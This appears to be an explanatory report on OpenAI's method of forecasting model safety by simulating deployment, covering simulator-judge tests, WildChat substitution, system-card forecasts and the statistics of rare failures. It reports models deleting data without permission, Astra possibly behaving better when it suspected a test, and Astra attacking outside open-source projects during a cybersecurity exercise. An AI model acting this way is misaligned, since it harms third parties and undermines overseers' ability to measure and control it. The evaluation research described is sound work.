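Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested it on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only connections to some network services. A judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. The simulation fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without any of this access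 and 49.5% with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers had revised the simulator's instructions over eight rounds to fool this judge, while also improving the judge. A different judge might detect flaws that this one missed. The tasks also came only from traffic for which OpenAI had a complete copy of the code, so they may have been easier to simulate than the rest of the traffic.

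*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents in batches of 100 simulated conversations, each of which takes less than ten minutes. The tests have caught failed tool calls before they reached customers. But the bank uses invented responses for every tool that can change a record, so the tests cannot show whether an action has the right effect on its real systems. Nubank therefore uses simulation to screen out faulty versions and bases its release decisions on how real customers fare in live evaluation.

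### The conversations left out

Apart from the coding tasks, the OpenAI study covers only part of the company's traffic. The researchers used ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" versions of the models, which reason at length before they answer, and only from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data. They left out

- business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise
- software that reaches the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API)
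- Codex
- OpenAI's own employees
- temporary chats
- conversations with file attachments.

These groups could easily differ from the rest. People may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, and a request with an attached contract gives the model more to misread. A hospital or bank that builds its own product on the API cannot assume the published rates will hold for its own users.

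The comparison after release shows how well OpenAI can predict its grader's verdicts on this slice of the traffic. It doesn't help with the excluded groups, because it leaves them out too. It also uses the same grader, so if the grader missed half of all harassment both before and after release, the forecast would look no worse.

The bounds that were useful for the assistant's tool-using tasks are almost useless here, because when a behaviour is rare, even a small omitted share of conversations can contain most of the cases. If the omitted conversations made up only 1% of the total and all contained the misbehaviour, the overall rate would be at least 1,000 per 100,000, three times the highest rate measured for GPT-5.4.

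The simulation also produces only one reply per conversation, and the model being tested did not write the earlier replies. The simulation therefore cannot show a user and that model gradually leading each other astray. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments, but the researchers give no details.

### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

Outside evaluators cannot repeat the main study because its conversations are private. The researchers, all at OpenAI, tested whether outsiders could use WildChat, the public chat collection from the LENS study. They drew 100,000 of its conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply.

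The average error with WildChat was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT traffic. This is a good result for conversations that were two to three years old. An outside evaluator could use WildChat to tell a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000. It is less useful for detecting that a new model misbehaves 1.5 times as often as the last. When Williams and colleagues used it to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

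*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines where the method fails. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Six of the tracked behaviours, including false claims about tools, mostly concern longer tasks in which the model acts for the user. The errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the others, so WildChat is a poor guide to the failures of AI agents.

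Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's reasoning, which OpenAI's grader used to judge whether a false statement was deliberate. Without the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold in the main paper, a difference that could be due to chance. The increase was greater for some behaviours, such as concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled when Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning.

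An evaluator can also use WildChat to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 of its prompts from 15 models made by four companies, and had GPT-5.4 judge them. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging invented conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll do not know whether this is because ordinary chats reveal something about serious risks or because both rankings mostly reflect general quality. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using a different judge made little difference, but that judge was also OpenAI's.

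The study checked the accuracy of WildChat forecasts only for OpenAI's models, and earlier OpenAI models had produced the WildChat conversations. Outsiders can't know how far to trust the forecast rates for another company's models until that company compares them with its own traffic.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI now includes simulated rates in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The forum version of OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards", but the company has published the forecasts more readily than the scorecards.

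OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) gives forecasts but calls the method experimental and warns of "significant biases". By the time OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), it had changed the simulation so much that it could no longer fairly compare those forecasts with the real rates. OpenAI says it will prioritize such checks in future cards. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old simulation and graders working until the check is complete, even if better ones are available.

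For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that release, OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that poor responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It reported changes that were significant at the 10% level, without allowing for the number of categories tested, so up to one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed. OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic, and the median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. Because the traffic was the same, these errors measure only how realistic the simulation is.

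OpenAI partly checked one forecast. The simulation of employees' coding work suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored its employees' real use of the model, it saw increases of a similar size.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) applies the method to 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. Astra's replies received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%, so the reduction is unlikely to be due to chance.

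Astra may have behaved better partly because it suspected a test. Its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed this suspicion, the reduction was 57%. This makes the explanation less likely, though a model can suspect a test without saying so. OpenAI adds that the results do not directly measure how Astra will behave for customers, whose work differs from that of OpenAI's employees.

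### No failures in n cases

A severe failure may be so rare that it never appears in the sample. Suppose an evaluator grades n independent cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

For small r, ln(1 − r) is very close to −r, so r ≈ 3/n. With no failures in 300 cases, the evaluator can put the rate below about 1%. With no failures in 100,000 cases, the limit is 0.003%.

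By the same rule, an evaluator would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A sample of one million would have less than a 10% chance of including one. OpenAI says its simulation cannot measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages.

The limit assumes that the cases are independent and that the grader catches every failure. If 100,000 requests come from 1,000 templates, and all requests from a template succeed or fail together, the evaluator has only 1,000 independent cases, and the limit is 0.3%. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles.

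The limit for new kinds of misbehaviour needs a wider margin. With about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, the simple rule would give a limit of 0.0004%, but Williams and colleagues claim only that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of the traffic. They assumed that their automated search would find anything that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. The evidence that the search is this sensitive is limited. In a retrospective test, it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was fairly common.

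A low upper limit does not show that a model has improved. Kaur calculates how strongly a clean result on 520 prompts supports the claim that a developer has halved the rate of harmful answers. If the old rate was 1%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely with the halved rate as with the old one, which is strong evidence. If the old rate was 0.1%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely, because either model would probably pass.

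### Oversampling risky requests

Evaluators can learn more about rare failures by drawing more cases from the places where they expect failures. They record each case's chance of selection, which is not known for OpenAI's challenging prompts, so they can weight the results to represent real traffic. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future versions of their method.

Suppose 1% of requests belong to a risky group in which 2% fail, and only 0.001% of the other requests fail. The overall failure rate is 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.001%, or about 0.021%. A random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about two failures, and the standard error of the estimated rate would be 0.0145 percentage points, more than two-thirds of the rate.

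If the evaluator instead takes 5,000 requests from each group and weights the two rates by 0.01 and 0.99, the standard error falls to 0.00485 points. A simple random sample would need about 89,000 requests to reach the same standard error.

The gain depends on the other requests being very safe. The next table shows the standard errors, in percentage points, for three possible failure rates among those requests.

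| Failure rate of the other requests | Random sample | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.0145 | 0.0049 |
| 0.01% | 0.0173 | 0.0141 |
| 0.02% | 0.0199 | 0.0199 |

At 0.01% the gain nearly disappears, because the equal split examines only half as many of the requests that make up 99% of the traffic. The most precise design gives each group a number of cases proportional to p√(r(1 − r)), where p is its share of traffic and r its failure rate. At 0.01% this puts about 12% of the cases in the risky group and lowers the standard error to 0.0113 points. But the evaluator has to guess the failure rates before choosing the design.

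The sample may not reveal a bad guess. If the true failure rate among the other requests is 0.001%, a sample of 5,000 of them will contain no failures 95% of the time. The evaluator would then calculate a standard error of only about 0.002 percentage points, which is much too small. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate among those requests could still be as high as 0.06%, which would make the overall rate about 0.08%, four times the estimate. If a failure turns up, it adds 0.02 points to the estimate, nearly doubling it.

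The method also requires someone to recognise risky requests before seeing the answers, and to know how common those requests are. A UK AI Security Institute test in OpenAI's card for Astra shows what happens when their frequency is unknown. The institute gave the model very difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked open-source software projects outside the exercise, although its reasoning often included the possibility that the environment might be simulated. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked such projects in two of 500 runs.

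A random sample of ordinary traffic might never have included such a situation, so the test found a danger that deployment simulation could easily miss. But nobody knows how often Astra's users put it in that position. If one session in 10,000 were like the first version of the exercise, and the model behaved the same way, such attacks would occur in about 0.0012% of sessions. At one in 100, the figure would be 0.12%.
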